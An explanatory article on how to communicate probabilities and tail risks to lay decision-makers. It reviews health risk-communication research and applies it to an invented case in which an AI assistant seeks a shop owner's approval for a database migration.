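# Communicating Probabilities and Tail Risks of Proposed Actions to Lay Decision-Makers

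## What has to be communicated, and to whom

Risk communication means telling people what may go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, so that they can decide what to do. Doctors do this before an operation, and emergency planners do it before a flood. AI assistants that act on a person's behalf need to do it too, because they propose plans with uncertain consequences and must often ask permission to go ahead. The assistant may have worked through those consequences in detail, but the person giving permission usually has not and may know little beyond what the request contains.

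The decision-maker, also called the principal, is the person who must approve or refuse the plan and on whose behalf the AI system acts. The risk statement is the part of the request that sets out what may happen and how likely it is. Suppose a shop owner's AI assistant asks to migrate her database, which means moving her orders, customer details, stock lists and accounts from one computer system to another. The move will probably go well, but it may knock the shop offline for a while, and there is a very small chance that it destroys every record she has. She knows her business thoroughly, but she has never studied statistics and does not know how databases fail.

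### The parts of a risk

*On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes risk analysis as envisioning how the future will turn out if one takes a certain course of action, or takes none. The analysis produces a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence. A list suits the shop owner better than a single figure would, because a migration can go wrong in several ways, some far more serious than others.

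The likelihood entry is a probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), or the equivalent percentage or count. It means little until the reader knows which group of cases it refers to, called the reference class. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient whose doctor tells her that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. She may take this as a share of her own sexual encounters, when the doctor meant a share of all patients who take the drug. Readers can misunderstand the risk of a database migration in the same way. "A 10 in 10,000 chance of losing records" could mean that ten migrations in 10,000 destroy every record, but a hurried reader could think that this migration will lose ten customer records out of 10,000, which most shops would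 survive.

The consequence entry must include the severity, meaning how bad the outcome would be for those it affects. In its lexicon of risk terms, the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) counts disruption and economic loss as harm, along with injury, and a benefit that fails to arrive can count too. According to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a description of a risk usually also identifies what could be lost. One of its examples is the ability to carry on an economic activity, which is what the shop owner has at stake.

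A probability also needs a time window in which the outcome might occur. Engineers generally state probabilities per unit of time, such as per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, while OPSS ties the probability of harm to the expected duration of the hazard. For a single job such as a migration, the natural window is the job and its aftermath. The risk statement should give the length of that aftermath, since a damaged record may not be discovered until weeks later.

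The baseline is the chance of the same outcome if the owner does nothing or chooses the alternative. Bonner and colleagues include the chance of harm "if no action is taken" among the things a patient has to know. Without a baseline, a reader may attribute the whole risk to the plan, including the part she would face anyway.

A tail risk is an outcome with a small probability and very large harm. The expected loss is the average loss over many repetitions. It equals the probability of each scenario multiplied by its loss, summed over all scenarios.

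### An invented example

The invented figures below describe the shop owner's choice, based on 10,000 imagined migrations of the same kind. Under plan A, the assistant migrates the database now. Under plan B, it first runs a £4,000 test of the backup (the spare copy of the records) and then migrates.

*Invented example: outcomes per 10,000 migrations*

| Outcome | Loss to the shop | Plan A: migrate now | Plan B: test the backup first |
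|---|---|---|---|
| Clean migration | none | 9,200 | 9,600 |
| Short outage | £3,000 | 700 | 380 |
| Long outage | £60,000 | 90 | 19 |
| Permanent loss of all records | £2 million, which closes the business | 10 | 1 |
| Extra cost, whatever happens | | none | £4,000 |

The tail risk is the permanent loss of all records. Plan B is the baseline for plan A, so the most important comparison is a 10 in 10,000 chance of that loss against a 1 in 10,000 chance. The owner could also stay on the old database, which has its own risks, and a real request would need a column for that option.

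Plan A has the lower expected loss, at £2,750 against £4,428 including the cost of the test, but in that calculation losing the business is only as bad as about 667 short outages. Some owners would accept that equivalence. An owner with savings and a second income might reasonably migrate now and keep the £4,000. Another, whose family lives off the shop, might gladly pay it to cut the chance of ruin by a factor of ten. Neither is making a mistake, because weighing a risk correctly means deciding as you would, by your own values, if you understood the chances, the harms and the alternatives.

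Under this definition, the owner's decision to approve or refuse doesn't prove whether she understood the danger. Bonner and colleagues apply a similar standard to patient decision aids, the leaflets and tools that set out medical options. Developers should help patients make informed choices and avoid presenting the numbers in a way that nudges them towards one treatment. This rule is probably even more important for an AI assistant's request for approval, because the same system wrote both the plan and the account of its dangers.

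### Three ways of reading the numbers

The owner can use the table in several ways, and researchers distinguish between them because a presentation that makes one easy may not help with another.

She may want to know a single probability, such as the chance that plan A destroys the records. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) calls this a point task. The answer is 10 in 10,000, which she can read from one cell.

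She may want to know how much the backup test helps. That is a difference task, in which the reader evaluates the gap between two or more probabilities. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, give the example of a risk that rises from 3% to 4.5%. A writer can accurately present this change as the two percentages, an increase of 1.5 percentage points, or an increase of 50%.

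To approve or refuse, she has to combine everything. For every 10,000 migrations, plan B avoids 9 permanent losses, 71 long outages and 320 short ones, and she must set those gains against £4,000 that she will certainly spend. Researchers call this a synthesis task, and Benda, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *How Synthesis Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format*, devote a separate article to it. A request for approval always ends in synthesis, though the owner can hardly get there if she has misread the single probabilities or the differences. (The same research programme distinguishes two more tasks: following a probability over time, and working out what a piece of evidence such as a positive test result implies.)

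### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

These categories come from the Making Numbers Meaningful project, a systematic review of research on how to present health numbers, funded by the US National Library of Medicine. According to *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025), the review included only studies that gave patients or other lay people the same health-related figures in at least two formats and measured the effect quantitatively. The team searched seven databases and the contents pages of four journals, and found 316 eligible articles on probabilities. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, an earlier article from the same review, reports a search up to January 2019 and an update in September 2020, so some recent work may be missing.

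"Lay" has a narrow meaning here. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient Evidence for Interactive or Animated Graphics for Communicating Probability*, use it to mean "not medically trained", so a statistician could count as a lay reader of a leaflet about surgery. The shop owner is lay in two respects, since she lacks training in both statistics and databases. But she is the expert on the harms, because she knows better than the assistant what a week without orders would do to her.

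The reviewers broke each study into findings rather than asking which format works best overall. A finding is one comparison of formats, for one reading task, on one measured outcome. An experiment that compares percentages, icon arrays (grids of symbols with the affected cases marked) and bar charts contains three pairwise comparisons. If it measures recall, the ability to pick out the best treatment, and the choice of treatment, it yields nine findings. The outcomes across the review include whether people remember a number, whether they can do sums with it, how large a risk feels to them, whether they trust the information, and what they do.

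At least two reviewers then rated each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, weighing such things as sample size, statistical methods and the quality of the measures. They counted 7 or more as high and 4.5 to 6.5 as moderate, and drew no conclusions from anything lower. Finally they graded the evidence for each conclusion by combining credibility with consistency:

| Grade | What the findings must look like |
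|---|---|
| Strong | Two or more findings, all of high credibility or a mix of high and moderate, that agree closely |
| Moderate | Two or more moderate-credibility findings that agree closely, or a group that includes high-credibility findings and agrees less closely |
| Weak | Two or more moderate-credibility findings that agree less closely, or one high-credibility finding alone |
| Insufficient | Too few credible findings, or findings that point in opposite directions |

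The grades are easy to misread. The reviewers judged consistency by the statistical significance and direction of effects, so "strong" means that an effect is well established, though it may be small. "Weak" can describe a good experiment that nobody has repeated. For example, Benda and colleagues rate as weak the evidence on whether people find it easier to answer questions about differences from percentages or from counts, although it rests on a large and highly credible study. The credibility scores are expert judgements, and Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker acknowledge that the work reflects their own biases as well as their experience.

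Sorting the evidence this finely leaves few studies in each category. In the first of their two articles on single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues reviewed 218 findings from 99 articles but rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient. Benda and colleagues report the same for differences, based on 53 findings from 35 studies. Most of these experiments were too different to combine, so an "insufficient" rating doesn't mean that two formats work equally well.

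Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker's main conclusion is that no format is best for every purpose. For example, a relative difference ("halves the risk") makes a treatment seem more effective than the two underlying probabilities do, but people calculate more accurately from the probabilities. A communicator who wants to persuade would therefore choose a different format from one who wants to inform, even with the same evidence. The two editors are also using the review to check 35 recommendations from an international collaboration on patient decision aids. Some recommendations have strong support across several tasks and outcomes, while for others the evidence is mixed, weak or absent.

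A request for approval should help the decision-maker weigh the risks correctly, and the review has no outcome that measures exactly this. The closest outcomes are intentions and behaviour, for which the evidence is limited. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found far stronger evidence on how formats change perceptions of a risk than on how they change health behaviour or intentions. Even a clear effect on behaviour would not show that a format helps people weigh risks correctly, because a format can change what people choose without bringing the choice closer to their own values.

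Applying the review's results to plans proposed by an AI system is also an inference, not one of the review's findings. It has some support, because a count such as 10 in 10,000 is about as hard to understand whether it concerns a drug or a database, and Bonner and colleagues suggest that their advice may be useful in other fields where people need an unbiased account of probabilities. The inference is safest for basic tasks such as reading and comparing numbers, and less safe for feelings, trust and choice, which could well depend on the subject and the source of the message.

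Similar doubts arise even within medicine. In *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication*, Schapira (2025) notes that some study participants were patients in care, while others were students, members of jury pools or online survey respondents. Someone being treated for cancer may respond to a format differently from a healthy person imagining an illness. The studies reported education, literacy and income too unevenly for the reviewers to test whether these factors matter, and Schapira notes a shortage of research on trust and changes in behaviour. Like a patient, the shop owner faces a real decision and would bear the loss herself, but she is risking her livelihood rather than her body, and her adviser is a machine.

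Research outside health can fill part of the gap. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) reviews 413 experiments on communicating uncertainty from a range of disciplines. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* is closer to the shop owner's situation. In that study, managers worked through problems about manufacturing, a tax audit, an auction and quality control, with the figures given as either percentages or linked counts. But the managers had to work out what a piece of evidence implied, whereas the owner has to decide whether a plan is worth its risks.

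## Frequencies, percentages and denominators

An assistant can write the chance that plan A destroys the shop's records as 0.1%, 10 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. These are equal, but readers respond to them differently. The first is a percentage. The second is a simple frequency, a count out of a round number that the writer can keep the same for every risk. The third uses the 1-in-X format, in which the numerator (the top number of the fraction) is always one, so the denominator (the bottom number) changes with the size of the risk.

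Whichever format the assistant picks, the sentence needs a reference class and a time window. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" and equally accepts "10%" in place of "10 in 100". It advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which gives neither the reference class nor the time window. A complete sentence for the shop owner would be "Of every 10,000 migrations like this one, 10 permanently destroy all the shop's records, either during the move or in the 60 days after it."

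The words "like this one" matter because the assistant may know how often such migrations fail without knowing whether hers will. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a study of how to present the results of a risk calculator, advises against the phrase "your risk" for the same reason. The calculator's statistics describe groups and rely on limited information about each person.

### Remembering, comparing and calculating

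Neither percentages nor simple frequencies are clearly better for helping people find a number on the page or remember it later. In one study by Woloshin and Schwartz, which Ancker and colleagues rate as highly credible, readers of a table of drug facts identified the figures better from percentages than from counts per 1,000 or from both formats together. Two less credible experiments contradict each other, and others found no difference.

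The size of the denominator may matter too. In a small experiment by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, people remembered frequencies out of 100 or 1,000 better than frequencies out of 5,000 or 10,000, mostly because they forgot the larger denominators. This is a drawback of "10 in 10,000", since an owner who remembers only the 10 no longer knows how likely the outcome is. Extra decimal places seem to make percentages harder to recall, so if the assistant's estimate is 0.104%, it should write 0.1%.

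There is weak evidence that simple frequencies with a shared denominator work better than 1-in-X for picking the larger of two risks. Two highly credible findings support this. A third showed no difference between the two formats, though people in that study did better with 1-in-X than with percentages, and a fourth showed no overall difference. The 1-in-X format could cause errors because the bigger number belongs to the smaller risk. Ancker and colleagues give the example of 10 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000, which become 1 in 100 and 1 in 250. A reader in a hurry could mistake 1 in 250 for the larger risk.

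The evidence is firmer for calculation, where four credible findings show that people work out relationships between probabilities more accurately when the denominators match. The reviewers grade this evidence as strong. For example, 25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000 are easier to work with than 1 in 40 and 1 in 20. The reviewers could not determine whether percentages or counts work better. Two highly credible findings favour percentages, another showed no difference, and one moderately credible finding favours counts with a common denominator for working out cumulative risk. The reviewers also consider it poor practice to make readers calculate, so an assistant comparing risks of 10 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 should give the shop owner the difference, 9 in 10,000.

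*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) finds strong support for the existing recommendations that writers of decision aids keep denominators consistent and avoid the 1-in-X format. The main argument against 1-in-X is that it makes risks feel larger.

### Why "1 in 1,000" feels larger

In 16 of 22 credible findings, people who read a risk in the 1-in-X format thought it more likely, or felt more worried about it, than people who read the same risk in another format. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as strong. There is also moderate evidence, from two of three findings, that the 1-in-X format more strongly influences what people say they intend to do. By contrast, five credible comparisons of percentages with simple frequencies found no difference in how likely the event seemed. None of the five measured worry,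 so percentages and simple frequencies could still differ in how much they worry people.

In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026), 244 volunteers read about four invented medicines, each with one possible side effect, and estimated their own risk of getting it. Some people read percentages and others frequencies, and some saw the chance of having the side effect ("1 in 1,000") while others saw the chance of avoiding it ("999 in 1,000"). At stated risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, people who read frequencies expected more harm than people who read percentages, but at 0.01% there was no significant difference.

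That last result may just reflect the answer scale, which accepted only whole percentages. People could not enter a figure between 0% and 1%, which also makes the result at 0.1% hard to interpret. In every format, people put their own risk well above the figure they were given, although the instructions told them that individual risks vary. The gap between frequencies and percentages was also not significantly different for people who read "999 in 1,000", which has no lone "1". So counts in general may raise expectations, in addition to any effect specific to the 1-in-X format.

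The COVID-19 study had a similar result. Percentages made the risk seem lowest, and "x out of 100", "x out of 1,000" and "1 in x" made it seem progressively higher. The review, however, found that a risk seems equally large as a percentage or a simple frequency. The safest conclusion is probably that 1-in-X makes a risk seem larger, and that simple frequencies may make it seem slightly larger in some settings.

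Nobody has settled why 1-in-X has this effect. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, which found the same bias outside medicine, suggests that the "1" brings to mind a single, identifiable case, and that a single victim tends to evoke more empathy than a group. The shop owner can easily picture the one shop in a thousand that fails as her own, even though a lost database is not a victim in the usual sense.

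Pighin et al. (2023) point out that researchers have studied the 1-in-X effect by showing each person one format and one probability at a time, with nothing to compare it to. These results are therefore less relevant to her when a request sets plan A beside plan B than when an assistant writes only "there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything".

### Denominator neglect and ratio bias

Denominator neglect means judging a ratio mainly by its numerator. It can lead to ratio bias, in which the same chance feels larger when expressed in larger numbers, so 100 in 1,000 feels more likely than 1 in 10. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a survey of reviews, reports this pattern from a 2007 review by Lipkus.

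The evidence for this idea is weaker than its fame suggests. Ancker and colleagues describe two classic experiments by Yamagishi in which increasing the numerator affected people's feelings more than changing the denominator did. But only one of five other findings that compared rates with different numerators and denominators showed any difference in how likely the event seemed. The reviewers call the overall evidence inconsistent and draw no conclusion from it.

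Denominator neglect also can't explain the 1-in-X effect, because it predicts the opposite. Someone who looks only at numerators should find 10 in 10,000 more alarming than 1 in 1,000. In the COVID-19 study, "x out of 1,000" seemed more likely than "x out of 100", as ratio bias predicts, but "1 in x" seemed the most likely despite having the smallest numerator, so there are probably two separate effects.

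The table shows what this means for the risk of permanent loss.

| Format | Plan A | Plan B | What it does to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.1% | 0.01% | Feels smallest in some studies; the whole difference between the plans sits in one decimal place |
| Simple frequency | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | The numerators alone give the right comparison; the reader may forget the 10,000 |
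| 1-in-X | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Plan A's risk probably feels larger than in the other formats; both numerators are 1, and the safer plan has the bigger number |

A constant denominator makes denominator neglect much less harmful. If the owner ignores the 10,000 and compares only the 10 and the 1, she still sees that plan A is ten times as likely to destroy her records. If the risks are written as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, ignoring the denominators makes the plans look equal. But even with a constant denominator, an owner who overlooks the 10,000 won't see how small both risks are. She may be as frightened by 10 in 10,000 as by 10 in 100, which is one argument for pictures that also show the unaffected cases.

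A writer can also mislead with accurate figures by changing the denominator. For example, the assistant could make plan A look worse by writing 100 in 100,000. A sensible rule is to express every outcome, including the common ones, with the smallest round denominator that gives whole numbers for all of them. In this example it is 10,000, so the short outages become 700 in 10,000, even though 7 in 100 would be easier to read alone. One drawback is that plan B's simple frequency, 1 in 10,000, is also a 1-in-X number and may feel larger than it should.

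### When a check raises a flag

The owner has a harder problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose that before migrating under plan A, the assistant runs an automatic check for dangerous migrations, meaning those that would end in a long outage or permanent loss. In the invented example, 100 of 10,000 migrations are dangerous, or 10 in 1,000. The check flags 90% of dangerous migrations and 9% of safe ones, and it has just flagged the owner's.

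Many people would conclude that the danger is now about 90%. Counting through 1,000 imagined migrations gives a very different answer:

- 10 of the 1,000 migrations are dangerous, and the check flags 9 of them.
- The other 990 are safe, and the check flags 89 of them.
- The check therefore raises 98 flags, of which 9 are correct.

Of the 98 migrations the check flags, 9 are dangerous, or about 9%. False alarms outnumber correct ones because far more migrations are safe than dangerous. Of the 902 migrations the check doesn't flag, only one is dangerous.

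Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result from the percentages:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The calculation is short, but the owner would have to know which numbers to multiply and why it includes 0.99. With the counts, she only has to add 9 and 89.

Researchers call linked counts like these natural frequencies. In the first of their two articles on single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues reserve the term for a series of figures that come from one pool of cases and are used to apply Bayes' theorem, which they note is its original meaning. The counts are "natural" because the 10 and the 990 preserve how rare danger is. If the assistant wrote instead that the check flags 90 in 100 dangerous migrations and 9 in 100 safe ones, those would be simple frequencies. They would leave out how rare danger is, so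 the owner would have to multiply it back in, just as she would with the percentages.

### How much natural frequencies help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage started this line of research in 1995, when they gave people Bayesian problems in different formats and found more correct answers with natural frequencies. According to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, their second study found no difference between percentages of a group ("9% of safe migrations") and probabilities for a single case ("a 9% chance") when the question asked for a probability. The benefit of natural frequencies therefore seems to come from linking the counts, not just from talking about groups, although later re-analyses of the same data found fewer correct answers to problems about individuals.

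McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile the next twenty years of experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and to clarify what counts as a natural frequency. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, the completed analysis found that 24% of people solved the problems with natural frequencies, against 4% with probabilities. The success rate was six times higher with natural frequencies, but about three in four people still got the wrong answer. Weber and colleagues attribute part of this failure to "frequency phobia", a reluctance to work with the counts as given.

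*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) shows both the benefit and its limits. In the trial, 167 medical students and 162 psychology students each answered in two formats, in random order. The problem was much like the shop owner's. Of 1,000 people, 10 had a virus, and a test came back positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990. With natural frequencies, 36.2% of the students correctly worked out that 8 of the 103 people who tested positive were infected.

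The other format used odds and likelihood ratios. The odds compare infected people with uninfected ones, here 10 to 990, and a positive result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 8, they become 80 to 990. Only 21.6% of answers were correct in this format, and the students also found natural frequencies easier to understand. But the advantage came largely from the medical students. Among the psychology students, who are probably closer to the shop owner, the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also did not test ordinary percentages, so it can't show that natural frequencies work better than percentages.

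The result reversed when the students had to interpret two positive tests in a row: 4.9% succeeded with natural frequencies and 10.6% with likelihood ratios. Counts are awkward here because the reader has to turn them back into percentages and apply those to the people who tested positive the first time. With likelihood ratios, the reader only has to multiply by 8 again. Of the 119 students who had solved the first problem with natural frequencies, only 12 solved the second.

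In the migration example, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 10, because the check flags 90% of dangerous migrations and 9% of safe ones. One flag raises the odds from 10:990 to 100:990. A flag from a second, equally accurate and independent check would raise them to 1,000:990, or about even. About 8 of every 16 migrations with two flags are dangerous. The assistant should do this arithmetic and give the owner the final counts. It should also tell her if the checks are not independent. Two checks that examine the same log file may well make the same mistake, in which case the second flag adds much less evidence.

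The wording of the question also matters. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* tested a similar problem about internet security and found about 14.5% correct answers with both percentages and natural frequencies. The question asked "what is the likelihood", and several people gave replies such as "very likely", which the researchers could not count as correct. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* found that when the question referred to a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if asked for a probability than for a frequency, even when the data were frequencies. An assistant that has counted 98 flags should therefore give its answer out of 98 and not switch to a new group of 500 migrations.

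### Are frequencies always better than percentages?

Many authors make a much broader claim than these experiments support. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From numerical to empathy*, write that people understand risks more easily as frequencies than as probabilities, giving "X-in-100" and "1-in-X" as examples. Their experiment found the smallest errors with X-in-100, but it had only 60 participants, health professionals who priced gambles. The survey that reports Lipkus's review also lists natural frequencies as the easiest number format, but does so among general tips on presenting numbers, with no mention of tests or evidence. Counting any "X in 100" as a natural frequency makes the results on flags and medical tests seem to prove that writers should never use percentages.

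Studies of tasks that require combining probabilities don't prove that frequencies are better for a reader who only needs to know how often migrations destroy records. For that simpler task the evidence is divided, and some of the most credible studies favour percentages, both for finding a figure in a table and for calculating with it. A percentage is itself a count out of 100, so it already has the constant denominator that makes simple frequencies easy to compare. Ancker and colleagues found no number format that people consistently prefer, and the one credible comparison of trust found no difference between percentages and 1-in-X.

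When people have to work out what a flag or a test result means, more of them reach the right answer from linked counts for one group than from separate probabilities. Even with counts, most people get it wrong, so they should be given the answer. The evidence does not support the broader claim that any frequency is better than any percentage.

The assistant could reasonably express the risk of permanent loss as either 0.1% against 0.01% or 10 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000. The COVID-19 study suggests giving both formats for balance, but readers in Woloshin and Schwartz's study did worse with both than with percentages alone. Simple frequencies seem slightly better here because the percentages fall below one, and a reader who misplaces a zero will be wrong by a factor of ten. This judgement applies to very rare outcomes and would not hold for a risk of 7%.

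## Absolute and relative differences between the plan and its alternatives

The assistant has written that the chance of permanent loss is 10 in 10,000 for migrating now (plan A) and 1 in 10,000 for testing the backup first (plan B). It still has to tell the owner how much difference the test would make. It could truthfully write "The test cuts the risk by 90%" or "The test prevents 9 losses in 10,000 migrations", but the test sounds worth £4,000 only in the first version.

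### Three measures of the same gap

If p(A) is the chance of permanent loss under plan A and p(B) the chance under plan B, the usual measures are:

- **Absolute difference** = p(A) − p(B) = 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, which is 9 in 10,000 or 0.09 percentage points.
- **Relative difference** = (p(A) − p(B)) ÷ p(A) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.001 = 0.9, so the test lowers the risk by 90%.
- **Number needed to treat** = 1 ÷ (p(A) − p(B)) = 1 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,111. In medicine this is the number of patients who must take a treatment for one of them to avoid the harm. Here it means one loss avoided for every 1,111 migrations with a tested backup.

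The relative difference depends on which plan is the baseline. The formula above divides by plan A's risk. Dividing by plan B's risk instead gives 9, so migrating now raises the risk of permanent loss by 900%, to ten times plan B's risk. The absolute difference is 9 in 10,000 whichever plan is the baseline.

An owner given the number needed to treat may multiply it by the price of a test. At £4,000 each, 1,111 tests cost about £4.4 million, more than twice the £2 million loss they prevent. The same tests would also avoid about 8 long outages and 36 short ones, but would still cost more than they save on average. That average might be reason enough for a company that runs thousands of migrations to skip the tests, but it may not be for the owner, who will run only one.

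Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies, found that people see a treatment as more effective, and are more willing to adopt it, when its benefit is presented as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. People understood the two formats about equally well, although the estimate was imprecise. They understood the number needed to treat less well than either. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reported the same effect on intentions in 14 of 17 findings and graded the evidence as strong.

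Describing a benefit in relative rather than absolute terms can have a large effect on people's choices. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 57% of patients chose a hypothetical medicine whose benefit was described in relative terms, while only 15% chose an equally effective one whose benefit was described in absolute terms.

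*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a format that persuades people still leaves them choosing by their own values. The 2,978 volunteers imagined that a doctor had offered them statins for high cholesterol. They rated how much they would mind heart disease, a daily pill and a cost of $50 a month, then read about the benefit in one of six formats, all based on a 6% ten-year risk that statins cut by 30%. Of those who read the relative figure, 74% decided to take the pills, compared with 51% to 56% for the five absolute formats.

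In every format, people who minded heart disease more were more likely to accept. But the relative figure raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points whatever people's values were. The trial's statistical model gave a 66% chance of accepting for a person who read the relative figure and was at the lower quartile of concern about heart disease, relative to concern about cost and taking pills, compared with 63% for a person at the upper quartile who read an absolute figure. The wording therefore affected acceptance slightly more than a considerable difference in values did. The choices were hypothetical, and the trial can't show what each person would have chosen with a full understanding of the risk.

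### Why a relative figure needs its baseline

"90% lower" describes every row of this table, which keeps the owner's £2 million loss and changes only the baseline.

| Risk without the test | Risk with the test | Absolute difference | Number needed to treat | Average loss avoided per migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 | 900 in 10,000 | 11 | £180,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 1,111 | £1,800 |
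| 10 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million | 1.1 million | £1.80 |

Almost anyone would pay £4,000 for the test in the top row, but almost nobody would in the bottom row. An owner who knows only that the test cuts the risk by 90% can't tell which row applies to her, so she has to guess the baseline risk.

Farmer and colleagues measured how well people guess. In March 2019 they worked with BBC News on two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version reported that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chance of the condition by 50%. The other reported that doctors had diagnosed it in about 9 in 100 people who ate that much, compared with 19 in 100 who ate less than one portion a week. The researchers received 1,093 usable responses to a survey at the end of the story.

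Readers of the relative version who had to estimate the two absolute risks missed the higher one by a median of 11 per 100 and the lower one by 6. Readers of the absolute version who had to state the same risks had median errors of 0, but they were recalling numbers they had just read, while the first group was estimating numbers it had never seen. The experiment therefore shows that people can't reliably supply a missing baseline, but not that they reason better with absolute figures.

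The random assignment was also incomplete, because the website showed the absolute version by default and could switch readers to the relative version only if their browser settings allowed it. As a result, 647 respondents had read the absolute version and 446 the relative one. People with restrictive browser settings may differ from other readers. The respondents were volunteers with an average age of 52, and about 80% had a degree.

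The median guesses were 17 and 9 per 100, close to the true 19 and 9, because the guesses that were too high balanced those that were too low. But 97% of individuals were wrong, and the shop owner decides alone. She has probably never seen a database migration fail, so she also has less to go on than a reader who has watched relatives grow old. Farmer and colleagues doubt that a crowd would do as well with a baseline of 1 in 10,000.

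Readers found the two versions equally interesting and easy to understand. Ratings of the relative version fell only among people who had tried to estimate the absolute risks before rating it, which suggests that they hadn't noticed this information was missing until they needed it. An owner could read "90% lower" and feel that she had understood it, yet have no idea how large the risk was.

Stating the baseline is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee understanding. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) gave 101 Brazilian dentists an invented scenario in which 4 in 100 patients with untreated gum disease lose several teeth. Treatment lowers this to 3 in 100, and treatment with antibiotics lowers it to 2. Half the dentists read these counts, and the others read the 4% baseline with relative reductions of 25% and 50%. All of them then had to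 say how many patients in 100 would keep their teeth because of each treatment. The correct answers were 1 and 2.

| Result | Absolute numbers | Relative reduction plus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for treatment alone | 33% | 25% |
| Correct for treatment with antibiotics | 50% | 29% |
| Correct for both | 31% | 25% |
| Answered 20 or more | 45% | 69% |

Of the three comparisons of correct answers, only the one for antibiotic treatment was statistically significant. Dentists given relative figures often wrongly answered 25 and 50, as if every patient would otherwise have lost teeth. Dentists given absolute numbers often wrongly answered 97 and 98, so they credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them without it. This may also explain why, unexpectedly, the dentists given absolute numbers rated the treatments as more effective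 than the others did.

The shop owner could make the same mistake. If the assistant writes that 9,999 of 10,000 shops keep their records when they test the backup, she may think the test saved the records of all 9,999. The assistant should add that 9,990 would have kept their records without the test.

### Gains and losses

The assistant also has to choose between describing what could go wrong (a loss frame) and what could go right (a gain frame). In a loss frame, the test lowers the chance of losing all the records from 10 to 1 in 10,000. In a gain frame, it raises the chance of keeping them from 9,990 to 9,999 in 10,000. The relative figure depends heavily on the frame, since the same change is a 90% fall in the chance of losing the records and a rise of about 0.09% in the chance of keeping them.

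*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, a survey of general practitioners, found that 68% would take medication to cut their risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, while 18% would take it when the same benefit was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second wording changes two things at once, replacing a relative figure with absolute ones and a loss with a gain. Farmer and colleagues describe a trial that separates these changes. Among doctors who read about a new drug, 94% called it effective when they saw a relative fall in mortality, 68% when they saw an absolute fall, and 52% when they saw the equivalent absolute rise in survival.

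Gain frames can also make an option more attractive. *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, a review of such experiments, reports that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival rates instead of death rates. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in those that examined real decisions. These results probably differ from the drug trial because the drug's numbers described its benefit, while the surgery's numbers included the danger of the operation itself. A fall in deaths looks bigger than a small rise in an already high survival rate, but the danger of an operation sounds milder when expressed as a survival rate.

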